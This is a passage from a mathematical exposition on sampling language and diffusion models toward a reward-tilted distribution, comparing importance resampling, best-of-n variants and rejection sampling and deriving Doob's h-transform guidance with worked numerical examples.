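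Zhao and colleagues point out that the average weight is an unbiased estimate of $Z$, but that estimates based on the shares are biased. The bias comes from dividing by a random sum. In the example, reweighting can't add the third answer to a batch that missed it, and the other batches don't fully make up for this. Over many batches of 100, the estimated mean reward averages 0.76, but the true value is 0.83. If the weights are bounded, the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

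The usual measure of how much a batch is worth is its effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2} \approx n\, \frac{Z^2}{\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]}.$$

The effective sample size is $n$ if all weights are equal and close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. For the three answers, $\mathbb{E}_p[w^2] = 35.6$ and $Z^2 = 4.46$, so the effective sample size is about 12.5% of the number of draws. As a rule of thumb, 100 draws from the base model are as informative as 12 or 13 from the target.

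The effective sample size computed from a batch can be badly misleading. A typical batch of 100 contains the first answer 90 times, the second 9 times and the third once, and its effective sample size is 12.5. A batch with 91 copies of the first answer, 9 of the second and none of the third has an effective sample size of 43. The second batch looks better because it is missing the third answer, which carries a quarter of the target's probability.

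The reciprocal of the long-run fraction, 7.99 here, equals the average of $p^*(x)/p(x)$ over outputs from the target. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage by this average, with larger values meaning worse coverage. A developer can improve coverage by drawing from another model $q$ and using the weights $p(x)w(x)/q(x)$. If $q$ were the target, all the weights would equal $Z$ and no draw would be wasted.

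A finite $Z$ is not enough to justify this method, because $\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]$ can still be infinite. With a standard Gaussian base and $r = x^2$, the target exists for $\beta > 2$, but the second moment of the weight is finite only for $\beta > 4$. For $\beta$ between 2 and 4, the effective fraction falls towards zero as the batch grows, and the estimates converge more slowly than the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$. At $\beta = 2.2$, the error of the average weight falls roughly like $n^{-0.09}$, so halving it takes about 2,000 times as many draws.

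### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws $n$ outputs and returns the one with the highest reward. It needs neither $M$ nor $\beta$, which helps to explain its popularity. To find its output distribution, suppose that no two outputs have the same reward. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a base-model output has a reward of at most $r(x)$, and $F^-(x)$ the probability that its reward is strictly lower. The highest of $n$ rewards is at most $r(x)$ exactly when all $n$ are, so

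$$P_{\text{best-of-}n}(x) = F(x)^n - F^-(x)^n.$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive this formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. With $n = 4$, best-of-$n$ returns the first of the three answers with probability $0.9^4 = 0.656$, the second with probability $0.99^4 - 0.9^4 = 0.304$, and the third with probability $1 - 0.99^4 = 0.039$.

The target probabilities at $\beta = 0.5$ are 0.426, 0.315 and 0.259, and best-of-n does not match them for any $n$. At $n = 30$ the third answer has almost the right probability, 0.260, but the probability of the first has fallen to 0.042. The smallest total variation distance from the target is 0.18, at $n = 8$. As $n$ grows, best-of-n converges to always giving the best answer, which is the limit of the target as $\beta \to 0$.

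The mismatch arises because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards. If the third answer's reward were 20 instead of 2, best-of-n would behave the same. When each output has a very small probability, the formula becomes approximately $p(x) \cdot nF(x)^{n-1}$. This is a tilted distribution with $\log F(x)$ as the reward and $1/(n-1)$ as the temperature.

Even so, best-of-n raises the reward efficiently. With $n = 4$, the mean reward in the example is 0.383, at a KL divergence of 0.218 nats from the base model. The tilted distribution with the same mean reward has $\beta \approx 0.86$ and a KL divergence of 0.191 nats, the smallest possible for that mean reward. Best-of-4 is therefore close to the best trade-off, but it corresponds to a much milder tilt than $\beta = 0.5$. Huang and colleagues prove that a large $n$ can also reduce real quality when the reward model is imperfect.

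For many years papers gave the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model as

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ from the base model is exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$ when the reward is continuous. In that case $F(x)$, the probability that a base model sample has a reward no higher than that of $x$, is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base model and has density $nu^{n-1}$ under best-of-$n$. The divergence is therefore $\log n + (n-1)\mathbb{E}[\log u]$, where the expectation is under best-of-$n$ and equals $-1/n$. Beirami and colleagues proved that in general the formula is only an upper bound. For example, with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

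The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the $n$ draws. If every output has probability at most $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, or 0.02 nats for $n = 100$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$. Long texts often satisfy this condition, but short answers often don't. The formula is very loose once $n$ times the probability of the best output is well above 1. For the three answers at $n = 4$, it gives 0.636 nats, nearly three times the true value, and so greatly overstates how far best-of-n has moved from the base model.

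For such cases, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that uses the base probability $\varepsilon$ of the selected output:

$$\begin{aligned} d_n(\varepsilon) = {} & (1-\varepsilon)^n \left(\log n + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{n-1}{n}\right) \\ & + \left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right) \log \frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}. \end{aligned}$$

It never exceeds the old formula, and in the example it averages 0.287 nats. They conjecture that its average is always at least the true divergence, and they found no exception in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

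### Soft best-of-n

Best-of-n becomes importance resampling if the sampler replaces "take the highest reward" with "choose at random in proportion to the weights". Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, study this version under the name soft best-of-n. Its exact output distribution is

$$P_n(x) = p(x)\,w(x)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{n}{w(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} w(x_i)}\right],$$

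where the $x_i$ are the other draws. At $n = 1$ this is the base model. As $n$ grows, the average weight in the denominator approaches $Z$ and the distribution approaches $p^*$.

| Distribution | First | Second | Third | Total variation distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.656 | 0.305 | 0.039 | 0.230 |
| Soft best-of-4 | 0.739 | 0.225 | 0.036 | 0.312 |
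| Best-of-100 | 0.000 | 0.366 | 0.634 | 0.426 |
| Soft best-of-100 | 0.457 | 0.327 | 0.216 | 0.043 |

With only four draws, the soft version is further from the target than plain best-of-n. Few batches of four contain a good answer, and the soft version sometimes selects a worse answer even when a good one is available. It does better at larger $n$, where it converges to the target while best-of-n overshoots it.

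Verdun and colleagues bound the error by

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, P_n) \le \log\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]}{Z^2} - 1\right)\right).$$

The ratio in the bracket is the reciprocal of the effective fraction, so both results depend on the same quantity. The bound is useless if the second moment is infinite. The paper also shows that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the error is guaranteed to be at most $\epsilon$ when $\beta \ge 1/\log(1 + 4n\epsilon)$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, 160 draws are enough at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 550,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

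For bounded weights, the KL divergence falls like $1/n^2$, so they are wrong to state that the $1/n$ rate can't be improved. This follows from expanding the expectation in $P_n$, which shows that each probability is off by a term of order $1/n$. For example, if two equally likely answers have weights 1 and 3, the second should have probability 0.75, and soft best-of-n gives it about $0.75 - 0.19/n$. In the three-answer example at $n = 100$, the bound is 0.068 nats and the true divergence is 0.005. The bound is safe to use, but it can greatly overstate the number of draws needed.

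### Best-of-Poisson

Another variant of best-of-n makes the number of draws random. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) draw a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$ and add one so that there is always at least one output. They then generate that many outputs and return the one with the highest reward. They call this method best-of-Poisson.

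Their analysis assumes that rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 under the base model. The highest reward is then at most $u$ with probability $u\,e^{-\mu(1-u)}$, where the factor $u$ comes from the guaranteed draw and the exponential from the Poisson number of others. Differentiating gives the density

$$q_\mu(u) = (1 + \mu u)\, e^{-\mu(1-u)}.$$

The tilted density for a uniform reward $u$ is proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$. Best-of-Poisson has nearly this exponential shape, while the best-of-n density is proportional to $u^{n-1}$. Khalaf and colleagues found numerically that best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base model exceeds that of the tilt with the same mean reward by at most 0.007 nats. At $\mu = 3$, or four draws on average, the excess is about 0.0007 nats. For best-of-4 it is also small, at 0.019 nats.

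Khalaf and colleagues argue that the uniform assumption is not very restrictive, because a developer can replace each reward by its rank among base-model outputs. But the result then approximates a tilt by rank, which ignores the size of the gap between two rewards. Ranking also doesn't make a reward uniform if it takes only a few values. For the three answers, best-of-Poisson with $\mu = 3$ gives probabilities of 0.667, 0.294 and 0.039, almost the same as best-of-4. A developer who wants the tilt for the original reward should use soft best-of-n with enough draws.

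### Approximate rejection sampling

Exact rejection sampling is impossible when the weight has no upper bound. Block and Polyanskiy study how close a sampler can come to the target by choosing one of $n$ base-model draws. They pick a cutoff, remove outputs with weights above it from the target, and apply ordinary rejection sampling to what remains. This causes a total variation error equal to the target's probability above the cutoff. A higher cutoff reduces this error but requires more draws.

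Removing the outputs with the highest rewards is a strange choice for reward tilting, because clipping their weights at the cutoff keeps them and the error is no larger. With a standard Gaussian base, $r = x$ and $\beta = 1$, the target is a Gaussian centred at 1. Clipping the reward at 3 takes about 12 draws per sample and gives an error of at most 2.3%, while clipping at 4 takes about 33 and gives at most 0.14%. With $r = x^2$ and $\beta = 2.2$, however, guaranteeing an error of at most 2.3% takes about 50 billion draws per sample, because so much of the target's probability is far out in the tails.

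Often a developer knows only some overall measure of how far the target is from the base model. For many such measures, Block and Polyanskiy show how many draws are sufficient. For the KL divergence $D = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p)$ and a permitted error $\epsilon$, their bound grows like $e^{4D/\epsilon}$. For the chi-squared divergence, $\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]/Z^2 - 1$, it grows only like $1/\epsilon$, up to a logarithmic factor.

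In the three-answer example, exact sampling takes 26 draws on average if the highest reward is known. If we know only that the chi-squared divergence is 7, the bound for a 10% error is about 940 draws. If we know only that the KL divergence is 0.917, the bound is more than $10^{16}$. These two bounds cover the worst target with the given divergence, so a particular target may need far fewer draws. But Block and Polyanskiy also prove that for some targets the number of draws must grow exponentially in $D/\epsilon$.

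### Why rare rewards are expensive

A short argument from the same paper limits every method in this section. Suppose a sampler draws $n$ outputs and returns one of them, by any rule at all. It can return an output from a set $A$ only if at least one draw landed in $A$, and this has probability at most $n\,p(A)$. To give $A$ its target probability, the sampler therefore needs

$$n \ge \frac{p^*(A)}{p(A)}.$$

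For the third answer this ratio is about 26, so no rule for choosing among finished outputs can succeed with fewer draws. The base model produces too few good outputs. The average number of draws in rejection sampling with the tight bound equals this ratio.

Under a hard constraint, rejection sampling draws outputs until one lands in the permitted set $A$. Importance resampling and best-of-n, with ties broken at random, both pick a random permitted output from the batch. Whenever any of the three methods finds a permitted output, it returns an exact sample from $p$ restricted to $A$. If $p(A) = 0.001$, finding one takes 1,000 draws on average, and about 6,900 draws are needed for a 99.9% chance of success.

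High rewards are even rarer among long outputs. Verdun and colleagues consider a sequence of $m$ independent tokens whose reward is the average of token rewards between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sequence's reward exceeds the mean by at least $\epsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, this bound is about one in 7 at 100 tokens and less than one in 400 million at 1,000. The effective sample size shrinks similarly if the weight is a product of independent factors. If each token's factor reduces it to 99% of its previous value, 37% remains after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000.

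Choosing token by token avoids this growth. If each token independently has reward 0 or 1 with equal probability, taking the better of two candidates at every position raises the mean reward per token from 0.5 to 0.75, whatever the length. Real tokens aren't independent, though, and when only finished texts have rewards, choosing well at each step requires the h-function.

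## Correcting each generation step with Doob's h-transform

The h-function of a partial output is the average weight of its completions when the base model continues from there. For the first $t$ tokens $x_{1:t}$ of a text,

$$h(x_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\,w(x) \mid x_{1:t}\,].$$

For a finished text, $h$ equals the weight $w(x)$, because there are no continuations left to average over. At the empty text, the average covers every text the base model can generate, so $h$ is $Z$. Given $h$, a sampler can draw from $p^*$ one token at a time, without discarding any output, by multiplying the base probability of each candidate token by $h(\text{next})/h(\text{current})$. Doob applied this ratio to Brownian motion in 1957.

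### The exact stepwise sampler

The values of $h$ at one step determine its values at the step before:

$$h(x_{1:t}) = \sum_{x_{t+1}} p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t})\, h(x_{1:t+1}).$$

The recursion averages in two stages, first over the completions of each candidate token and then over the candidates. It starts from the weights of finished texts and works backwards to give $h$ for every partial text.

The corrected probabilities are

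$$p^h(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t})\, \frac{h(x_{1:t+1})}{h(x_{1:t})}.$$

By the recursion, they sum to one over the candidates. The probability of a whole text is their product, in which every intermediate $h$ appears once above the line and once below it. Only the last and the first survive:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})\, \frac{h(x_{1:t})}{h(x_{1:t-1})} = p(x)\, \frac{w(x)}{Z} = p^*(x).$$

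*A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) uses the same cancellation. Stopping the product at step $t$ gives $p(x_{1:t})\,h(x_{1:t})/Z$, so the sampler's unfinished texts have the same distribution as the openings of texts drawn from $p^*$. The sampler never divides by zero, because it has zero probability of reaching an opening where $h = 0$.

The argument also applies to masked diffusion models, which start from a sequence of blank positions and fill them in over several steps, in varying order rather than from left to right. *D-DOIT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) states the same theorem for these models, with partly filled sequences in place of partial texts. When a single step fills several positions, the base model chooses their tokens independently, but the corrected model in general can't, because $h$ depends on the combination. With the four letters of DNA, ten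 positions have about a million combinations, whereas a language model's next token has perhaps 50,000 candidates.

Both kinds of model start from a fixed state, the prompt or the blank sequence. If the starting state is random, the tilt generally changes its distribution too, as *DPRM* (2026) points out. The sampler must then draw the starting state with probability proportional to its base probability times its value of $h$.

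### The three answers as a tree

Suppose the three answers come from a model that writes at most two tokens. The first token is *a* with probability 0.9 or *b* with probability 0.1. Token *a* completes the first answer. Token *b* leads to the second answer with probability 0.9 and to the third with probability 0.1, so the base probabilities are the same as before.

At $\beta = 0.5$ the weights are 1, 7.39 and 54.6. So $h(a) = 1$ and $h(b) = 0.9 \times 7.39 + 0.1 \times 54.6 = 12.11$. At the start, $h = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 12.11 = 2.111$, which is $Z$.

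| Step | Base probability | $h(\text{next})/h(\text{current})$ | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to *a* | 0.9 | 0.474 | 0.426 |
| Start to *b* | 0.1 | 5.74 | 0.574 |
| *b* to second answer | 0.9 | 0.610 | 0.549 |
| *b* to third answer | 0.1 | 4.51 | 0.451 |

The first answer has probability 0.426, the second $0.574 \times 0.549 = 0.315$, and the third $0.574 \times 0.451 = 0.259$. These match the tilted probabilities we calculated directly.

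Rejection sampling needed about 26 draws per output for the same result. The value of $h$ at any point in generation, divided by the largest weight, 54.6, is the chance that the rejection sampler will accept an output completed from there. This chance is 1 in 26 at the start, 1 in 55 after *a* and about 1 in 4.5 after *b*. The corrected sampler uses $h$ to make *b* more likely before it generates any of the completion.

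The average must be over weights, not rewards. The mean reward after *b* is 1.1, and a sampler that used $e^{1.1/0.5} = 9.03$ instead of 12.11 would choose *b* with probability 0.50. This is too low because exponentiating the mean reward gives too little weight to the small chance of a very good answer.

Hard constraints can lead to a similar error. If a rule forbids the second answer, the correct probability of the third is $0.01/0.91$, or about 1.1%. Software that blocks the forbidden token only when it is about to be generated would still choose *b* 10% of the time and then have to give the third answer, which would appear about nine times as often as it should. The h-function avoids this because $h(b)$ is 0.1, the chance that the base model satisfies the rule after *b*.

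Weighting each token by its own reward is exact in the special case where the tokens are independent and the reward is a sum of token rewards. The weight is then a product of token weights $u(x_t)$, and future tokens contribute the same average factor whatever came before, so the correction reduces to $u(x_{t+1})/\mathbb{E}[u(x_{t+1})]$. In general, the recursion has to visit every possible continuation, so $h$ can be computed exactly only for small problems or rewards with special structure, and practical samplers estimate it.

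### From a ratio to an added drift

A diffusion sampler moves through a continuous space and can't list its next states. The same multiplication by $h(\text{next})/h(\text{current})$ then becomes a shift in the average direction of each step. Let

$$h_t(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,w(X_0) \mid X_t = x\,]$$

be the expected weight of the finished output given the noisy point $x$ at noise time $t$.

During a short sampling time $ds$, the base sampler moves from $y$ to a Gaussian point $y'$ with mean $y + b\,ds$ and variance $g^2 ds$ in each coordinate, where $b$ is the base drift. Over such a short distance, $\log h$ is nearly linear, with slope $v = \nabla \log h(y)$. The corrected density of $y'$ is therefore proportional to

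$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert y' - y - b\,ds \rVert^2}{2 g^2 ds} + v \cdot (y' - y)\right).$$

Completing the square gives a Gaussian with the same variance and mean $y + (b + g^2 v)\,ds$. This is Esscher's calculation on a tiny scale: an exponential tilt with slope $v$ moves a Gaussian's mean by its variance times $v$. Here the variance is $g^2 ds$, which is why the drift correction contains the squared noise level. The corrected process is

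$$dY_s = \left[-f\,Y_s + g^2\, \nabla \log p_{T-s}(Y_s) + g^2\, \nabla \log h_{T-s}(Y_s)\right] ds + g\, d\overline{W}_s.$$

With steps of finite length, $\log h$ is no longer exactly linear over a step, so shifting the mean is only an approximation.

Dandapanthula and Boffi give the full continuous-time proof, which uses three standard tools. One is the martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Along the base process, $h$ is a martingale because it is a forecast of the final weight. If new information were expected to raise the forecast, the forecast would already be too low. In the tree, $h$ moves from 2.111 to either 1 or 12.11, and the average of these two values, weighted by the base probabilities, is 2.111.

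Itô's formula is the chain rule for functions of noisy paths. It splits a small change in $h$ into a predictable part, proportional to $ds$, and a random part driven by the noise. A martingale has no predictable part, so only the random part remains:

$$dh = g\, \nabla h \cdot d\overline{W}_s.$$

Setting the predictable part to zero also gives a differential equation for $h$, the continuous form of the backward recursion:

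$$\partial_s h + b \cdot \nabla h + \tfrac{1}{2} g^2 \Delta h = 0.$$

Girsanov's theorem converts a reweighting of whole paths into a change of drift. Here, each path is weighted by the factor $L_s = h(Y_s)/h(Y_0)$, with $h$ taken at the matching noise time. This factor starts at 1 and, by Itô's formula, satisfies $dL_s = L_s\, g \nabla \log h \cdot d\overline{W}_s$. By the theorem, reweighting paths by $L$ has the same effect as adding a drift of $g \nabla \log h$ to the noise. The process multiplies its noise by $g$, so its drift changes by $g^2 \nabla \log h$. This step requires the average of $L$ to stay at 1, which is guaranteed by the Novikov condition, a bound on the size of the correction.

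The final factor depends only on where a path starts and ends. The corrected process therefore changes how often each output appears, but paths with the same start and output keep the same relative probabilities as under the base model.

Published formulas for the correction look different because their noise levels differ. *Inference-Time Alignment for Diffusion Models via Doob's Matching* (Chang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses noise of size $\sqrt{2}$ and adds $2\nabla \log h$. *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses noise of size 1 and adds $\nabla \log h$ to the score. The second paper's equation has a minus sign before the correction because its time runs backwards.

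The transform can also impose a condition that has probability zero, such as an exact endpoint. The density of reaching the endpoint takes the place of its probability, and the ratio still makes sense. For standard Brownian motion at $x$ with time $\tau$ left, the density of ending at $z$ is proportional to $\exp(-\lVert z-x \rVert^2/2\tau)$, so

$$\nabla \log h = \frac{z - x}{\tau}.$$

The added drift points straight at $z$, with the speed needed to reach it at the final time. *A framework for conditional diffusion modelling with applications in protein design* (Didi, Vargas and colleagues, 2023) applies the transform to exact constraints of this kind. In its main application, the generated protein must contain a given fragment, such as a binding site, at fixed coordinates. The paper also covers noisy observations, where $h$ is the expected likelihood of the observation.

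### The score of the tilted distribution

Bayes' rule leads to the same correction without any stochastic calculus. Draw a clean output from $p^*$ and add noise up to time $t$. If $k_t(x \mid x_0)$ is the density of the noisy point $x$ given the clean output $x_0$, the density of the result is

$$p^*_t(x) = \int \frac{p(x_0)\, w(x_0)}{Z}\, k_t(x \mid x_0)\, dx_0 = \frac{p_t(x)\, h_t(x)}{Z}.$$

The last step holds because $p(x_0)\,k_t(x \mid x_0)/p_t(x)$ is the density of the clean output given the noisy one. Taking logarithms and gradients removes $Z$:

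$$\nabla \log p^*_t(x) = \nabla \log p_t(x) + \nabla \log h_t(x).$$

The score of the tilted distribution is the base score plus the exact guidance, $\nabla \log h$. Replacing the base score with this sum in the stochastic sampler adds the drift $g^2 \nabla \log h$, the same drift that Girsanov's theorem gives. The deterministic sampler uses half the score term, so it needs half the correction. Both samplers should start from $p^*_T$. With enough noise, $X_T$ is almost independent of the clean output, so $h_T$ is nearly constant and the base model's starting noise is close enough to $p^*_T$ to use instead.

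The two derivations define $h$ slightly differently. The derivation from Bayes' rule takes the clean output from the noising process, while the one from Girsanov's theorem takes it from the sampler's continuation. The two definitions agree if the sampler reverses the noising exactly, which a sampler with a learned score doesn't do. Zhu and colleagues define $h$ through the learned sampler, so their target is a reweighting of the outputs that the model actually produces.

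The identity that links the score to the best guess of the clean output holds for $p$ and for $p^*$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\nabla \log h_t(x) = \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\left(\mathbb{E}^*[X_0 \mid X_t = x] - \mathbb{E}[X_0 \mid X_t = x]\right),$$

where $\mathbb{E}^*$ is the expectation when the clean output comes from $p^*$. Guidance is proportional to the difference between the two best guesses.

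In the first diffusion example, the data are $-1$ and $+1$ in equal proportion, with rewards of 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.5$. The target gives $+1$ a probability of 0.881. Given a noisy point $x$, the base model's estimate of the clean value is $\tanh(\alpha_t x/\sigma_t^2)$, and the target's is $\tanh(\alpha_t x/\sigma_t^2 + 1)$. At $x = 0$ the base estimate is 0 and the target's is 0.76, so guidance pushes to the right. When $x$ is far to either side, it almost determines the clean value, so the two estimates nearly agree and the guidance fades.

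In this example the reward is defined at only two points and has no gradient, but the noise makes the guidance smooth. Chang and colleagues show that, for bounded weights and a target distribution with bounded support, $h_t$ has bounded first and second derivatives at every positive noise level, even if the weight is discontinuous. Their bound on the first derivatives grows like $1/\sigma_t^2$ as the noise level goes to zero.

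### A Gaussian case with an exact solution

Let the base distribution be a Gaussian on the line with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, and let the reward be $-(x-a)^2$, which is highest at $a$. Multiplying the two exponentials and completing the square shows that the target is also Gaussian. With $\kappa = v/\beta$, its mean and variance are

$$\mu^* = \mu + \frac{2\kappa}{1+2\kappa}\,(a - \mu), \qquad v^* = \frac{v}{1+2\kappa}.$$

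The tilt moves the mean a fraction $2\kappa/(1+2\kappa)$ of the way to $a$ and reduces the variance by the same fraction, called the shrinkage factor. The table shows the result for $\mu = 0$, $v = 1$ and $a = 2$.

| $\beta$ | $\kappa$ | Shrinkage factor | Target mean | Target variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 1.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.952 | 1.905 | 0.048 |

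To reach this target step by step, the sampler needs $h_t$. Given a noisy point $x$, the clean output is Gaussian with mean and variance

$$m_t(x) = \mu + \frac{\alpha_t v\,(x - \alpha_t \mu)}{\alpha_t^2 v + \sigma_t^2}, \qquad v_t = \frac{v\,\sigma_t^2}{\alpha_t^2 v + \sigma_t^2}.$$

Averaging the weight over this Gaussian gives

$$h_t(x) = \left(1 + \frac{2v_t}{\beta}\right)^{-1/2} \exp\left(-\frac{(m_t(x) - a)^2}{\beta + 2v_t}\right),$$

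and therefore

$$\nabla \log h_t(x) = -\frac{\alpha_t v}{\alpha_t^2 v + \sigma_t^2} \cdot \frac{2\,(m_t(x) - a)}{\beta + 2 v_t}.$$

The guidance pulls the current best guess $m_t(x)$ towards $a$. The term $2v_t$ in the denominator weakens the pull while the output is still uncertain. Once the noise is gone, $v_t = 0$ and the guidance equals the gradient of $r/\beta$ at the finished output. At earlier times, evaluating the reward's gradient at the best guess leaves out $2v_t$, which makes the pull too strong.

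We can check the formula at a halfway point, with $\beta = 1$, $\alpha_t = \sigma_t = 1/\sqrt{2}$, and $\mu$, $v$ and $a$ as in the table. The base score is $-x$ and the guidance is $-0.5x + 1.414$. Their sum, $-1.5(x - 0.943)$, is the score of a Gaussian with mean 0.943 and variance 0.667. Noising the target directly gives the same mean, $1.333/\sqrt{2} = 0.943$, and the same variance, $0.333/2 + 1/2 = 0.667$.

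Dandapanthula and Boffi solve the problem in any number of dimensions, for a sampler whose starting noise is independent of its final output. The formulas then hold separately along each principal axis of the base distribution, with that axis's variance. The tilt moves the mean a larger fraction of the way to $a$ along axes where the base distribution varies more. If the variances along two axes are 1 and 0.01 and $\beta = 1$, the mean travels 67% of the way along the wide axis and only 2% along the narrow one.

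### One function under several names

Different fields have arrived at the h-function separately. The table gives its value after token *b* in each field's terms, at $\beta = 0.5$.

| Name | Field | In terms of $h$ | Value after *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| h-function | Probability theory | $h$ | 12.11 |
| Optimal twist | Particle methods | $h$ times any constant | 12.11 times the constant |
| Soft value | Reinforcement learning | $\log h$ | 2.49 |
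| Ideal noise-aware classifier | Diffusion guidance | $h$ divided by the largest weight | 0.222 |

In particle methods, a twist is a function that reweights partial outputs. Zhao and colleagues call twists optimal if multiplying the base probability of each partial output by its twist gives the distribution of partial outputs under $p^*$, up to a constant. That distribution is $p(x_{1:t})\,h(x_{1:t})/Z$, so the optimal twist is proportional to $h$. The constant may differ from step to step, because it cancels when the sampler normalizes over the next token. An estimate of $h$ therefore only needs to have the right ratios between candidate tokens.

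The soft value $V = \log h$ turns the recursion into

$$V(x_{1:t}) = \log \sum_{x_{t+1}} p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t})\, e^{V(x_{1:t+1})},$$

and the corrected probability of a token into its base probability times $e^{V(\text{next}) - V(\text{current})}$. Many papers use $\beta V$, which has the units of the reward. It equals the best achievable reward minus KL penalty from that point on, by the identity that gave $\beta \log Z$ for the whole problem. After *b*, the corrected sampler has a mean reward of 1.451 and a penalty of 0.204, and the difference is $0.5 \log 12.11 = 1.247$. Control theorists, who minimise costs, work with $-\log h$.

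In classifier guidance, the weight of a clean image is $p(y \mid x_0)$, the probability of the label $y$, and so

$$h_t(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,p(y \mid X_0) \mid X_t = x\,] = p_t(y \mid x).$$

This is the probability that an ideal classifier would give to the label given only the noisy image. The classifier has to be trained on noisy images, because one trained on clean images estimates something else. Similarly, for any reward with a maximum, $h_t(x)$ divided by the largest weight is the probability that the earlier coin lands heads given the noisy output. Zhu and colleagues use this construction to sample from any target whose density is at most a constant multiple of the base model's.

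Users of classifier guidance often multiply the guidance by a scale $c$ above 1 to strengthen the label's effect. This changes $h$ to $\mathbb{E}[w \mid x]^c$, whereas dividing the temperature by $c$ changes it to $\mathbb{E}[w^c \mid x]$. In the tree, halving $\beta$ to 0.25 raises $h(b)$ to 347, but squaring the old value gives only 147. As Mirafzali and Marinescu explain for classifier-free guidance, a widely used variant that needs no separate classifier, the scaled densities at different noise levels are not noisy versions of any single distribution. A sampler that follows them therefore doesn't reach the distribution tilted by $w^c$.

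## Conditions under which the h-transform gives the right distribution

For a language model, which starts from a fixed prompt and takes finitely many steps, the stepwise correction requires only that $Z$ be finite and positive. A diffusion sampler needs further conditions because it starts from random noise and its theory is set in continuous time. *Variance-Tilted Diffusion Models for Diverse Sampling* (2026) states that even the short derivation from Bayes' rule needs $p_t$ and $h_t$ to be positive and differentiable.

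### Bounded weights

Suppose the weight always lies between two positive constants $w_{\min}$ and $w_{\max}$. Since $h_t(x)$ is an average of weights, it lies between the same constants. Bayes' rule shows why the noise also makes it smooth:

$$h_t(x) = \frac{\int w(x_0)\, p(x_0)\, k_t(x \mid x_0)\, dx_0}{\int p(x_0)\, k_t(x \mid x_0)\, dx_0}.$$

The point $x$ appears only in the Gaussian noise density $k_t$, so differentiating $h_t$ never requires a derivative of the weight. The result is

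$$\nabla h_t(x) = \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\, \mathrm{Cov}\left(X_0, w(X_0) \mid X_t = x\right).$$

Chang and colleagues assume that every coordinate of an output lies between $-1$ and 1. The covariance is then at most $2w_{\max}$ in each coordinate, so each first derivative of $h_t$ is at most $2w_{\max}/\sigma_t^2$. Differentiating again bounds the second derivatives by $6w_{\max}/\sigma_t^4$.

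In the example with data at $-1$ and $+1$, the weights are 1 and 7.39, and

$$h_t(x) = 1 + \frac{6.39}{1 + \exp(-2\alpha_t x/\sigma_t^2)}.$$

This is a smooth step from 1 to 7.39 that gets steeper as the noise falls. The derivative bounds grow without limit as the noise approaches zero, so Chang and colleagues stop the sampler at a small positive noise level and divide the result by $\alpha_t$ to restore its scale.

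The lower bound $w_{\min}$ matters because the guidance is $\nabla h_t/h_t$, and when $h_t$ is tiny, a small error in its estimate can change this quotient greatly. The exact guidance stays finite even without the bound, since it equals $\alpha_t/\sigma_t^2$ times the difference between the best guesses of the clean output with and without the tilt. If no two outputs are more than $D$ apart, the length of the exact guidance is at most $\alpha_t D/\sigma_t^2$. *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (Jaiswal and Farooque, 2026) uses this limit for constraints where $w_{\min} = 0$.

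Chang and colleagues use the ratio $K = w_{\max}/w_{\min}$ as a condition number, which measures how strongly errors are magnified. In their bound on the sampler's KL error, $K$ multiplies both the error in the guidance and the error in the base model's score, because they measure these errors along the base model's paths and the tilted process can visit a region up to $K$ times as often. For rewards with range $R$, $K = e^{R/\beta}$. With the three answers, $K$ is 54.6 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 2,980 at $\beta = 0.25$. Better guidance alone doesn't make a strong tilt safe, because $K$ also multiplies the base model's score error.

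### The Novikov condition

The change of drift is valid only if the mean of the path factor $L_s = h(Y_s)/h(Y_0)$ stays at 1. In continuous time, zero drift in $L$ does not guarantee this.

The average of $L$ drops, for example, when Brownian motion in three dimensions starts at distance 1 from the origin and $h(x) = 1/\lVert x \rVert$. This function satisfies the backward equation everywhere except at the origin, which the uncorrected motion never hits, but the average of $L$ is only 0.68 at time 1. The added drift pulls paths towards the origin, where the drift is infinite, and 32% of the corrected paths have reached it by time 1.

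Novikov published a condition in the early 1970s that rules this out:

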